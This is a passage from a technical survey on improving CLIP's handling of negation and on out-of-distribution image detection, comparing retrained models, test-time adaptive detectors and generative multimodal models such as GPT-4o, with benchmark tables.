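Later work has mostly tried to improve CLIP's handling of negation in general, for image search and image generation as well as classification. The usual approach is to write captions that contain negation and retrain the text encoder on them.

Singh and colleagues used a language model to write negated versions of 228,246 captions, and trained CoN-CLIP on most of them. On captions held out from training, CoN-CLIP chose the true caption over the negated one 99.70% of the time, compared with 65.70% for CLIP. But the negated caption is always the wrong answer in this test, so, as Park and colleagues point out, a model can succeed without using the image.

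Alhamoud and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP gives all negated captions nearly the same embedding, whichever object they negate. Changing "this is a photo of" to "this is not a photo of" lowers CoN-CLIP's classification accuracy by 62.03 points. A model that understands negation should show such a drop, but accuracy would also fall sharply if "not a dog" and "not a cat" had become almost indistinguishable, so the result is hard to interpret.

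More varied captions work better. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 70 million captions, including sets of one correct and three misleading descriptions, and used an object detector to check that the negated objects were absent. Retraining on them raised CLIP's accuracy on NegBench's MS-COCO questions from 39.2% to 54.4%. Retraining on the ordinary captions of the same images lowered it to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negated captions. Park and colleagues trained NegationCLIP on only 229,000 image-text pairs, which raised accuracy on VALSE from 70.97% to 80.15%.

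*TNG-CLIP* (Cai, Thomason and Rostami, 2025) generates negated captions during training, so it doesn't need a dataset of them prepared in advance. For each image, it finds the most similar image in the batch and takes a noun from that image's caption that is missing from the original image's caption. A template then combines the original caption with the noun, as in "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around". TNG-CLIP also pairs each image with the full negation of an unrelated caption, much as CLIPN does. Together, these steps add about 2.5% to the training time.

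Cai and colleagues report these accuracies, all with CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Model | VALSE existence (chance 50%) | NegBench, MS-COCO questions (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.16% | 16.28% |
| CoN-CLIP | 74.15% | 15.70% |
| Retrained by Alhamoud and colleagues | 76.21% | 46.9% |
| NegationCLIP | 80.15% | – |
| TNG-CLIP | 81.64% | 52.5% |

The NegBench result for the original CLIP is less than half of the 39.2% that Alhamoud and colleagues measured, so only large differences between papers' results are informative. The best models still get nearly one in five VALSE pairs and almost half of the NegBench questions wrong.

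### Using what CLIP already encodes

Two papers from 2026 try to improve negation without changing CLIP's weights. Sammani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the internal values at layer 4 of the text encoder to tell 4,000 ordinary captions from their negated versions. It was right at least 99% of the time with three CLIP models. Shifting a negated query's internal values slightly in the direction defined by the classifier's weights improves image search. On 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", the shift raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%.

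The 99% is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem, because the classifier can separate the two groups of captions by detecting words such as "no", without any information about which object they apply to. The search results are more convincing. The shift did slightly better than retraining on millions of negated captions (53.1%), although retraining came out ahead when a different multimodal model judged the same search results.

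*Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLIPGlasses, which leaves CLIP unchanged but trains two added modules. One module extracts the negated content, such as "dog" from "no dog". The other sets a strength λ. The corrected similarity is the original similarity minus λ times the image's similarity to the negated content. CLIPGlasses scores 96.56% on Singh and colleagues' test, but only 34.51% on NegBench's MS-COCO questions. It keeps nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, while CoN-CLIP loses about three points in the same comparison.

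### Would better negation improve OOD detection?

No published experiment appears to answer this directly. The papers on retraining and on the 2026 methods report results for matching, search, classification or image generation, but not for OOD detection. CLIPN remains the main evidence, but it changes several things at once, including the prompts and the decision rule.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that negation alone would help. Suppose "no" worked so consistently that an image's similarity to the negated prompt fell in a straight line as its similarity to the class name rose:

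$$s^{\text{no}}_k=a-b\,s_k,\qquad b>0$$

The margin by which the class name beats its negation is then

$$s_k-s^{\text{no}}_k=(1+b)\,s_k-a$$

If *a* and *b* are the same for all classes and images, the class with the highest similarity always has the largest margin. Ranking images by this margin is therefore the same as ranking them by maximum similarity, which does much worse than MCM on ImageNet-1k. The correction in CLIPGlasses is close to this case because it subtracts a multiple of the similarity to "dog" from the similarity to "no dog".

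The negated prompt can add information only if *a* or *b* varies. In CLIPN, the "no" embedding may set a reference level for its class, so that a name that loosely fits many images needs a higher similarity than a more specific name. Comparing the class and "no" similarities also cancels any offset shared by an image's similarities to all texts, as MCM and NegLabel do. This would explain how CLIPN could succeed without understanding negation in general.

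Negation benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to OOD detection. CoN-CLIP's nearly identical embeddings for "no dog" and "no cat" are a serious fault in image search, but a detector could still use them as a shared reference, like the neutral phrases in CMA. Testing this directly would take fairly little compute because CoN-CLIP, NegationCLIP and TNG-CLIP all keep CLIP's original image encoder. Researchers could reuse the same image embeddings, change only the text embeddings, and compare each model's OOD detection performance with its negation score.

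## Adapting scores to the stream of test images

A word list fixed in advance can't reflect which unfamiliar images will arrive, whether the words come from a dictionary or a language model. Unlabelled test images provide this information. If a pet classifier keeps receiving photographs of farm machinery, a detector can use the clearest cases as examples when it scores later photographs. Detectors that do this have cut FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from NegLabel's 25.40% to about 10%. But a detector that learns from its own decisions can reinforce its mistakes, and this could be a bigger problem in use than it is on the usual test streams.

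### AdaNeg's memory of test images

Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *AdaNeg*, keep NegLabel's word list and add a memory. Their detector handles each image in five steps:

1. Compute the NegLabel score from the text embeddings.
2. If the score is below 0.25, treat the image as OOD and store its embedding. If the score is at least 0.75, treat it as ID and store it. Otherwise store nothing.
3. File an ID image under its best-matching class name and an OOD image under its best-matching negative label. Each name or label has room for ten images. Once it is full, a new image can only replace one with a less certain score.
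4. Combine each text embedding with the images filed under it to make a reference vector.
5. Apply NegLabel's formula to the reference vectors, and add a tenth of the result to the original score.

The simplest reference vector is an average. For a label *j* with text embedding $t_j$ and stored images $x_{j1},\dots,x_{jn}$, it is

$$r_j=\frac{t_j+\sum_{l}x_{jl}}{\lVert t_j+\sum_{l}x_{jl}\rVert}$$

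The full method makes a separate reference vector for each test image *v*, giving more weight to stored images that resemble it. Apart from rescaling to length one,

$$r_j(v)= \phi(v,t_j)\,t_j+\sum_{l}\phi(v,x_{jl})\,x_{jl},\qquad \phi(v,x)=e^{-5.5\,(1-\cos(v,x))}$$

A stored image with a cosine of 0.9 to the test image gets about nine times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.5. These image-specific references improve only slightly on averaged ones. On the far-OOD sets of OpenOOD, a benchmark that sorts OOD collections into near and far, AUROC is 94.85% with text alone, 96.20% with averaged references and 96.35% with image-specific ones.

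On the four usual OOD datasets, AdaNeg has an average FPR95 of 18.92% and an average AUROC of 96.66%. Compared with NegLabel, it cuts FPR95 on SUN by more than half, from 20.53% to 9.50%, but barely changes it on Places (35.59% to 34.34%). A separate paper, *TTL*, reports a similar average FPR95 for AdaNeg (19.22%). CSP has a slightly lower average FPR95 (17.51%) even though it uses no test images, but its AUROC is also lower.

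Two features of AdaNeg's memory affect its scores in ways that have little to do with what the images show. CLIP's image embeddings are much closer to each other than to text embeddings, so storing an image under a label raises the similarity of that label's reference vector to nearly every test image. Labels with stored images therefore dominate the memory score, and an ID class with none yet is at a disadvantage. AdaNeg also stores an image before computing the reference vectors, so the memory score compares the image partly with itself, which tends to confirm the original decision. The low weight of the memory score limits both effects.

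### CoEvo: updating the words as well

*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoEvo, which updates the negative labels as well as the stored images. CoEvo computes a preliminary score with 80% of the weight on text and 20% on stored images. If the image looks clearly OOD, CoEvo adds the five dictionary words that match it best to the negative labels. If the image looks clearly ID, CoEvo adds the five words that match it worst. It also stores the image. It then computes the final score with the weights swapped, because the stored images are more informative by then.

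The search for matching words covers every dictionary word not already on the list, so it can bring back words that NegLabel left out for being too close to the class names. This helps if "zebra" returns when images of zebras start to arrive, but "african daisy" can also return when "daisy" is an ID class.

Updating both parts lowers FPR95 by more than the two separate reductions combined. In Tang and colleagues' ablation on ImageNet-1k, FPR95 is 24.97% with no updates, 21.77% with new words only, 17.41% with stored images only and 10.22% with both.

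The paper's abstract reports that CoEvo reduces FPR95 by 45.98%. This is a relative reduction from AdaNeg's 18.92% to 10.22%, or 8.70 percentage points. Compared with NegLabel, the reduction is 15.18 points. The reported 1.33% improvement in AUROC is also relative and amounts to 1.29 points. CSP is a stronger baseline than AdaNeg in the paper's results table, and CoEvo's FPR95 is 7.29 points, or 42%, lower than CSP's.

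### ANTS: describing the suspected OOD images

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ANTS*, turn suspected OOD test images into text. They take past images with a NegLabel score below 0.9 and keep the lower-scoring half of those. LLaVA then describes each one in a few words without naming the ID class that CLIP predicted, for example "A boat on water under a cloudy sky." These descriptions replace the negative labels in NegLabel's formula.

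General descriptions of this kind do not separate near-OOD images from ID ones well, since both may fit them. ANTS therefore has a second list, made up of lookalikes for ID classes. EOE proposes lookalikes for every class before testing, whereas ANTS uses them only for the 8% of classes that CLIP has predicted most often in the stream, assuming that OOD images are inflating their counts. Compared with using lookalikes for all classes, this reduces near-OOD FPR95 from 74.36% to 63.11%. The assumption suits ImageNet-1k, where all ID classes are equally common in the test set. In a user's stream, the most frequently predicted classes may just be the most common ones.

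The final score is a weighted average of the scores from the two lists, with more weight on the list that gives the suspected OOD images lower scores. A user therefore doesn't have to say in advance whether to expect near-OOD or far-OOD images. ANTS reaches an FPR95 of 11.20% on the usual collections. The extra model adds little time on average, because ANTS calls it for only a small fraction of the images. ANTS takes 2.84 milliseconds per image in total, compared with 2.61 for NegLabel.

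### Keeping only the words that respond

Two other methods search for the existing words that are most useful for the current stream. Test-time activated negative labels (TANL), the method in *Activation Matters* (2026), picks dictionary words that respond strongly to test images the detector is confident about. It reduces FPR95 from 17.5%, the same as CSP's result, to 9.8%.

Dual distribution estimation (DDE) models the ID images and the response of the negative labels separately. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*, store up to 1,000 confident images of each kind, using AdaNeg's limits of 0.25 and 0.75. For each negative label *i*, let $q_i(x)$ be its share of the softmax over all class names and negative labels for image *x*. The label's usefulness is

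$$\Delta_i=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\text{OOD store}}q_i(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\text{ID store}}q_i(x)$$

DDE keeps the 500 highest-valued of 10,000 labels and applies NegLabel's formula to them. If "african daisy" mostly matches ordinary daisies, its value is negative and DDE drops it, so no language model is needed to identify it as a subtype.

On the ID side, DDE estimates the mean and spread of each class's image embeddings. It does the same for images that have the class as their second-best match, and counts similarity to these images against the class. This part mainly improves classification. On a stream that mixes ImageNet-1k with SUN, it raises the share of ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly from 53.43% to 62.69%, while word selection alone raises the share of OOD images rejected from 83.96% to 95.99%. Together with an adaptive threshold, the two parts give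 an FPR95 of 9.80% on the usual collections.

### TTL: learning new text vectors

TTL needs no word list, but it isn't training-free. It gives each ID class a second prompt, which starts as "a photo of a [class name]". The class name stays fixed while training adjusts the vectors for the words in front of it. If $o_k$ is the image's similarity to the learned prompt for class *k*, the probability that the image is OOD is

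$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{o_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{o_k/\tau}}$$

This is similar to CLIPN's comparison of ordinary and "no" prompts, except that the training data are the test images. For each batch of 64 images, MCM and an adaptive threshold provide provisional ID and OOD labels. Gradient steps then raise $p(x)$ for the supposed OOD images and lower it for the others. A bank stores the 2,048 learned text vectors farthest from the class names. The final score is the MCM score minus a small multiple of the image's highest similarity to any vector in the bank.

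TTL reduces MCM's FPR95 from 42.77% to 12.46%. Training raises the time per image from 8.18 to 11.40 milliseconds, but most of the benefit comes from the first 1,280 images. Stopping the updates there gives an FPR95 of 14.21% at 8.36 milliseconds per image.

### Gains over NegLabel

These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as ID. The near-OOD column averages NINCO and SSB-hard, another set of classes close to ImageNet's:

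| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | FPR95 reduction from NegLabel | Near-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 25.40% | 94.21% | – | 68.18–69.45% |
| AdaNeg | 18.92% | 96.66% | 6.48 points | 67.51% |
| TTL | 12.46% | 97.29% | 12.94 points | – |
| ANTS | 11.20% | 97.75% | 14.20 points | 60.98% |
| CoEvo | 10.22% | 97.95% | 15.18 points | 64.64% |
| DDE | 9.80% | 97.89% | 15.60 points | 58.64% |
| TANL | 9.8% | – | 15.6 points | – |

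The four best results differ by less than 1.5 points, which is too little to show which method is best. AdaNeg, ANTS, TANL and DDE share an author, but CoEvo and TTL come from other researchers and show gains of similar size. The gains are much smaller on near-OOD images, and even DDE accepts more than half of these images as in-distribution.

### How early mistakes reinforce themselves

A wrongly rejected ID image can make the detector reject similar images later. Suppose "daisy" is an ID class and the only negative label that matters at first is "african daisy". A simplified detector rejects images that score below 0.5 and, like CoEvo, adds five matching words to its negative labels after each rejection. The first photograph's similarities come from the daisy example in *NegRefine*, and the other numbers are invented. Each added word has a similarity of 0.32 to the later photographs.

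| Photograph | "daisy" | "african daisy" | Words added so far | Score with fixed list | Score with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.342 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.300 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.300 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

All three photographs show daisies. The detector makes one mistake with a fixed list and three with updates, because the rejected photographs add words for similar flowers, which then compete with "daisy". Learning only from confident decisions wouldn't prevent this, since the decision based on the score of 0.09 is confident but wrong. In a real stream, correctly stored daisies would counteract this effect, so the outcome depends on how many mistakes come early.

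AdaNeg avoids part of this loop by using the fixed NegLabel score to decide what to store. A wrong entry can lower later scores, but it can't change which images the memory stores as OOD. ANTS and DDE also select images by NegLabel's score, and TTL takes its provisional labels from MCM. CoEvo is the most exposed to this loop because it selects images by its own updated score. It skips images near the threshold, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their update rule may work poorly in very noisy or adversarial streams.

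Experiments confirm that wrong entries make detection worse. When Zhu and colleagues had LLaVA describe test images for ANTS without first filtering out likely ID images, far-OOD FPR95 was 43.87%, compared with 19.22% with the filter and 27.34% for NegLabel in the same comparison. TTL has an extra training loss that pushes its learned prompts away from the least certain of the supposed OOD images, many of which are probably ID. Without this loss, its FPR95 rises from 12.46% to 18.40%.

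### When OOD images are rare or common

The share of mistakes in the memory depends on how common OOD images are in the stream. Suppose the detector confidently mistakes 1% of ID images for OOD and stores them, along with every OOD image. About 1% of the images stored as OOD are mistakes if the stream has equal numbers of each, but the share rises to 91% if there are 1,000 ID images for every OOD image.

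Zhang and Zhang varied this ratio, using ImageNet-1k training images as ID and SUN as OOD. "AdaGap" is a version that becomes stricter about storing OOD images when most recent images look ID. The FPR95 values are:

| ID images per OOD image | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with AdaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.42% | 21.00% | 20.50% |
| 0.1 | 21.11% | 12.49% | 12.22% |
| 1 | 20.99% | 9.81% | 9.73% |
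| 10 | 20.92% | 15.61% | 12.98% |
| 100 | 21.48% | 20.71% | 15.61% |
| 1,000 | 23.69% | 26.28% | 18.43% |

AdaNeg's advantage over NegLabel is largest when the stream has equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images, and it nearly disappears when OOD images make up 1%. At 0.1%, AdaNeg does worse than NegLabel, which Zhang and Zhang traced to misclassified images in the memory. AdaGap fixes most of this problem, so it is worth adding to AdaNeg when OOD images are rare.

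CoEvo did better than NegLabel and AdaNeg at every ratio of OOD to ID images that Tang and colleagues tried, from 100:1 to 1:100. Their FPR95 values are probably the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, which is the reverse of the usual measure. If the values were shares of OOD images accepted, they would be whole percentages in the test with 100 OOD images, but CoEvo's value there is 14.77%. All five methods do have whole percentages in the test with 100 ID images and 10,000 OOD images. Methods can still be compared at the same ratio, although AdaNeg's apparent loss to NegLabel with 100 ID images (28% against 23%) is a difference of only five images.

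For DDE, Zhu and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the share of ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly and the share of OOD images that it rejects. This mean fell only from 78.00% to 76.87% as the noise rate rose from 0.1 to 0.7. They didn't test streams with OOD images as rare as one in a thousand, where AdaNeg failed.

### Order, length and batch size

Randomly reordering the test images hardly affects results. Three shuffles of the ImageNet-1k test gave AdaNeg AUROC values of 96.65%, 96.69% and 96.64%. This is an easy test because every shuffled stream has about the same mixture of images throughout. A stream is harder when the kind of OOD image changes along the way. Zhu and colleagues ran ANTS on NINCO followed by Textures, and in the opposite order, and report strong performance both ways. DDE beat earlier methods on a stream with heterogeneous OOD images, with a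 harmonic mean of 74.89% against 63.23% for unmodified CLIP. Neither test includes a long stretch of only ID images followed by a sudden arrival of OOD ones.

The detectors also need few images to adapt. With 50 images from ImageNet-1k and 40 from SUN, AdaNeg's FPR95 was 6%, compared with 14% for NegLabel. With 900 images, the rates were 10.12% and 20.44%, about the same improvement over NegLabel as with 90,000. Results from 90 images are imprecise, but TTL's success with early stopping also suggests that most of the adaptation happens quickly.

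Batch size matters little for TTL, which beat AdaNeg's result with batches of 8 to 512 images. Smaller batches would be a harder test because TTL sets its threshold from the spread of scores.

### Is the comparison with single-image detectors fair?

Detectors that use the stream have more information than MCM, NegLabel or CSP, which score each image separately. Comparing the two groups is reasonable for a user who processes many images anyway, because the additional images need no labels. It is less reasonable for a user who needs a dependable answer on the first image, or the same answer every time for the same photograph. Detectors that use the stream are also not zero-shot in the strictest sense.

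A more serious problem is that each benchmark stream contains OOD images from only one collection. AdaNeg starts each stream with an empty memory, so it can specialise in plants for one stream and textures for the next. A real stream may contain both, along with images unlike either.

Specialising in a collection can also improve the results for the wrong reason, because many SUN and Places images show an ImageNet-1k class and should be accepted. In *NegRefine*'s hand-checked samples, 26.2% of SUN images and 59.5% of Places images did. If these shares are representative, CoEvo, which accepts only 4.42% of SUN and 23.51% of Places, rejects at least 83% of these mislabelled images in SUN and 60% in Places. A memory built from one collection may capture its general look, such as wide views of landscapes and rooms, and lead the detector to reject images with that look even when they show a listed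 class. The rapid adaptation on SUN would fit this explanation.

A fairer test would mix several cleaned collections in one stream, vary how often OOD images appear, and fix the threshold before the stream begins. AUROC and FPR95 pool the scores from the whole stream after it ends, but a detector in use must decide on each image as it arrives. Zhu and colleagues make this distinction in the DDE paper, so they also measure accuracy with a threshold that the detector sets during the stream.

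### When no OOD images arrive

With no OOD images in the stream, everything a detector stores as OOD is a mistake. AdaGap deals with this case directly. If *m* is the estimated share of ID images among the last 10,000, the score below which AdaNeg stores an image as OOD becomes

$$0.5\,\bigl(1-\max(0.5,\,m)\bigr)$$

The limit is the usual 0.25 when half the images are ID and falls to 0.05 when 90% are. When all the images are ID, the limit is zero and AdaNeg stops storing images as OOD. The estimate of *m* depends on the detector's decisions, but a few errors do little harm. If the detector wrongly counts 1% of the images as OOD, the limit is 0.005, which still keeps nearly all images from being stored as OOD.

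The other methods have weaker protection. ANTS always keeps half of the images that score below 0.9, so in a stream of only ID images it would collect descriptions of ID images and use them as negative labels. CoEvo and TTL set their thresholds with a rule that splits the scores into two groups even when all the images are ID. TTL's loss also gives the supposed OOD group as much total weight as the ID group, however small the OOD group is, so a few misjudged images could influence the learned prompts as much as all the others combined.

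The DDE paper includes a stream with no OOD images, on which the full method raises classification accuracy from 66.62% to 71.14%. This shows that the class models still help, but it probably doesn't show how many ID images the detector would reject. Unmodified CLIP's 66.62% is close to its normal accuracy on ImageNet-1k, which suggests that rejections didn't count as errors. On the mixed stream with SUN, where they do count, it scores only 53.43%. Researchers would need to track the share of ID images rejected as the stream goes on to find out whether adaptation is safe without OOD images.

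## Asking generative multimodal models directly

A generative multimodal model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o takes images and text as input and writes text. It can act as an OOD detector by itself if the user supplies an image and the class names, and asks for one of the names or "none of these". For a photograph of a tractor and a list of pet breeds, the right answer is "none of these". ANTS and the MM-OOD method of Xu and colleagues instead use such models only to write labels or descriptions, and compute the score with CLIP.

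### Prompts with long class lists

Recent tests with long lists mostly measure classification, but they also show what happens when a model has no way to decline. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, put 1,000 ImageNet names into one prompt and told each model to choose one. The models sometimes answered with a name that wasn't on the list, and did so more often when annotators had found no ImageNet-1k class in the image:

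| Model | Off-list answers, images with one listed class | Off-list answers, images with no listed class |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9.3% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.1% | 42.5% |

If a user treated every off-list answer as a rejection, GPT-4o would accept 96% of the ID images in the first column but also 83.6% of the OOD images. This isn't a fair test of detection, because the prompt required a listed name. The prompt in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) discourages rejection even more by telling models to guess when uncertain and never to mention uncertainty.

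Off-list answers are also ambiguous, because the image may still show a listed class. Qwen3-VL labelled a suspension bridge "Brooklyn bridge", which is more specific than the listed class. Kisel and colleagues replace such answers with the listed name whose text embedding is closest. This gave the correct label for 23% of GPT-4o's off-list answers on images that do show a listed class. The replacement helps classification, but it would hide OOD images from a detector, because their off-list answers would also be replaced with listed names.

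*Beyond Retraining* (2025) let GPT-4o reply "unknown". With 25 known classes of everyday objects, GPT-4o performed about as well as the paper's own detector, which uses a much smaller vision-language model. GPT-4o did far worse than the detector with 65 kinds of flower and with 100 classes of clip art. The longer lists of classes may be part of the reason, but the type of image also changed.

### When the right answer is missing

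Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, test whether a model declines to answer multiple-choice questions about images that have no valid answer. There are three kinds of problem:

- The right answer is missing from the options.
- None of the options suits the question.
- The question doesn't fit the image.

The first kind is closest to OOD detection, because the question makes sense and only the right name is missing. In 2024, GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA-NeXT-34B both struggled with the benchmark to some extent.

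Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, ran the benchmark on LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters. Their prompts always included an option for declining, such as "None of the above". They then added an instruction not to guess and to reply "unanswerable" if the image didn't support an answer. "Both correct" is the share of problems for which the model answered the solvable version correctly and declined the unsolvable one:

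| Problem | Declined, option only | Declined, with instruction | Both correct, option only | Both correct, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer missing | 32.3% | 56.1% | 24.6% | 37.7% |
| Options don't suit the question | 65.3% | 87.2% | 37.2% | 50.5% |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 78.1% | 97.1% | 53.4% | 52.3% |

A "none" option alone isn't enough for this model, which still picks a wrong answer about two times in three when the right one is missing. The instruction helps with the first two kinds of problem, but it can cause needless refusals. On UNK-VQA, another benchmark of unanswerable questions, the instruction raised the refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 93.8%, but it lowered the rate of correct answers on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1%.

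*CLIP-UP* (2025) adds a small trained component that gives a generative model information from CLIP about how well the image and text match.

### Three ways to get a graded score

A plain answer accepts or rejects the image, so a user who wants to accept 95% of ID images has no threshold to adjust. There are three common ways to get a graded score.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the answers tend to be a few round or extreme values, so many images get the same score.

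Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model assigns to each word or piece of a word as it writes. A detector can use the average log-probability of the answer, or ask in a second prompt whether the answer is correct and take the probability of "True". These values are finer-grained than stated confidences, so ties are rare, but the user needs access to them. Computing a probability for every listed name is also slow. According to Kisel and colleagues, doing so for 1,000 names takes 1,000 times as long as an ordinary answer.

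The third way is to sample several answers to the same prompt and see how much they vary. Disagreement alone would be a poor OOD score, because five answers of "none of these" agree perfectly and would make the image look in-distribution. The share of answers that name a listed class avoids this problem, but with five samples it has only six possible values, and the model must generate five answers per image instead of one.

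No published test seems to compare the three methods by AUROC and FPR95 on a standard OOD benchmark. The closest evidence is from Hasanov and colleagues, who set a threshold for each score on separate validation problems and rejected answers below it. These are the results when the right answer is missing:

| Method | Solvable version correct | Unsolvable version declined | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
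| No added score | 81.1% | 32.3% | 24.6% |
| Stated confidence | 80.7% | 31.3% | 25.7% |
| Average log-probability | 61.6% | 78.7% | 41.3% |
| Probability that the answer is true | 59.2% | 77.7% | 38.7% |
| Disagreement among five samples | 68.1% | 66.8% | 36.9% |

Stated confidence barely changes the result. Token probabilities do best, but using them also loses many correct answers. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. When the question doesn't fit the image, all these scores give results between 52.4% and 54.9%, close to the 53.4% without any of them. The results also come from one small model choosing among a few options, which is much easier than choosing among 1,000 names.

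### How ties affect AUROC and FPR95

Ties do far more damage to FPR95 than to AUROC. Suppose a model gives every image either a high or a low score. Let *a* be the share of ID images with the high score and *b* the share of OOD images with it. Counting a tie as half a success,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

If *a* is at least 95%, the threshold can be set at the high score, and FPR95 is *b*. If *a* is even slightly lower, the threshold has to be set at the low score, which accepts every input, so FPR95 is 100%.

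*Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) asked models for a confidence in each of 200 ImageNet classes and in "none of these classes", applied a softmax to these numbers, and used the highest value for an ID class as the score. With iNaturalist as OOD, the open model InternVL2-76B had an AUROC of 96.43% and an FPR95 of 2.20% on a sample of the benchmark. On a sample about five times as large, its AUROC was almost the same, at 95.57%, but its FPR95 was 100%.

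The formula explains the jump. In the smaller sample, the results for all five OOD collections imply that about 95.1% of ID images had the high score, just above the 95% required. In the larger sample, the share must have been below 95%. An FPR95 of 100% therefore means only that there is no usable threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. The model may still be able to recognise OOD images.

The softmax can create further ties. With τ = 1, a confidence of 70 for "beagle" and 30 for "none of these classes" gives beagle a probability of about $1-e^{-40}$. Double-precision arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, the same as for confidences of 100 and 0. Subtracting one confidence from the other would keep the two cases distinct.

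### GPT-4o and CLIP on the same images

Kim and colleagues appear to be the only ones to report AUROC and FPR95 for generative models on standard OOD benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They used 23,031 images, a quarter of OpenOOD's ImageNet-200 benchmark. The scores include only usable answers, meaning those that followed the required format. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, here with a ViT-B/32 image encoder.

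| Model | Usable answers | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, SSB-hard | FPR95, all OOD | AUROC, all OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 100% | 62.27% | 71.48% | 61.42% | 83.54% |
| GPT-4o | 85.49% | 22.30% | 38.95% | 23.50% | 88.50% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.92% | 21.55% | 55.24% | 32.97% | 85.74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.39% | 52.92% | 78.41% | 49.01% | 73.69% |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.14% |
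| InternVL2-26B | 62.68% | 82.59% | 94.21% | 75.95% | 61.63% |

GPT-4o did much better than OpenCLIP, including on near-OOD images. OpenCLIP's FPR95 was still 58.54% on the images for which GPT-4o gave usable answers, so skipping hard images can't alone explain GPT-4o's advantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower FPR95 than OpenCLIP but also a lower AUROC, as one would expect if many of its scores are tied.

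With only the ten CIFAR-10 classes on the list, GPT-4o's FPR95 was 2.61%, compared with 26.76% for OpenCLIP. But only 66.42% of GPT-4o's answers were usable, perhaps because the pictures are tiny.

Leaving out unusable answers makes the generative models look better than they would in use, where a detector has to handle every image. Nearly all of GPT-4o's unusable answers on ImageNet-200 were statements that it couldn't identify the image. Kim and colleagues report that unusable answers were spread evenly across the datasets. If so, rejecting the image after each one would reject about 14.5% of ID images, and no threshold could accept 95% of ID images without accepting everything. Accepting the image instead would raise GPT-4o's FPR95 on iNaturalist from 2.06% to between 14.5% and 16.3%. Asking again might recover some of these answers, at extra cost.

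The order of the class names can also affect performance. InternVL2-26B did better when the classes most similar to an ID image came first in the prompt than when they came last or the order was random. CLIP doesn't have this problem because it embeds each name separately.

### ReGuide: suggesting names before answering

Kim and colleagues also introduced ReGuide, which lets the model propose alternatives before it decides. It has two stages:

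1. The model sees the image and suggests 20 class names that are visually similar to it and 20 that are dissimilar. The prompt forbids ID names, and the method removes any exact repeats.
2. The model sees the image again and gives a confidence for each ID name, each suggested name and "none of these classes". The score is still the highest softmax value for an ID name.

For example, one model had classified a photograph of a doughnut as "bagel", an ID class. With ReGuide, its answer was the suggested name "chocolate dipped donut".

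To limit costs, the researchers tested ReGuide on 4,170 images, 5% of the benchmark. FPR90 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 90% of ID images.

| Model | Usable answers | AUROC | FPR90 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 61.01% | 63.11% | 73.12% | 73.12% |
| With ReGuide | 86.14% | 93.19% | 10.24% | 10.27% |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.26% | 75.30% | 44.46% | 44.46% |
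| With ReGuide | 95.80% | 90.60% | 8.92% | 64.36% |
| GPT-4o | 87.58% | 89.85% | 15.62% | 19.34% |
| With ReGuide | 79.57% | 94.61% | 4.02% | 25.66% |

ReGuide raises AUROC for all three models. The image-specific suggestions matter a great deal. When InternVL2-26B instead received a fixed list that GPT-4o had written from the ID names alone, its AUROC rose only to 65.88%. Before ReGuide, this model rejected 26.88% of OOD images, even though it could answer "none of these classes". With ReGuide, it assigned 89.13% of them to "none" or a suggested name.

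FPR95 gets worse for the two stronger models because they also suggest better-fitting names for some ID images. GPT-4o labelled a canoe picture "kayaking gear" and a chimpanzee picture "monkey figurine". Kim and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous or inaccurate ImageNet labels and don't count it as a fault of ReGuide. That is reasonable for mislabelled images, but ZOC had the same problem when its captioner proposed "coffee" for an espresso. A user who lists "canoe" probably wants to accept a picture of a canoe even if another name describes more of the scene.

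### Cost and missing comparisons

The 200-class prompt takes 5,350 input tokens, and a full answer takes 1,936 output tokens because it includes a confidence for every class. Kim and colleagues' total costs work out to about 1.8 cents per image for GPT-4o, or 2.6 cents with ReGuide. Prices have changed since 2024, but the number of tokens grows with the list. At the same rate, 1,000 names would require almost 10,000 output tokens per image. Asking only for the best name and one confidence would be far cheaper, though the prompt would still need the whole list. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, the list of 1,000 names was too long for PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google.

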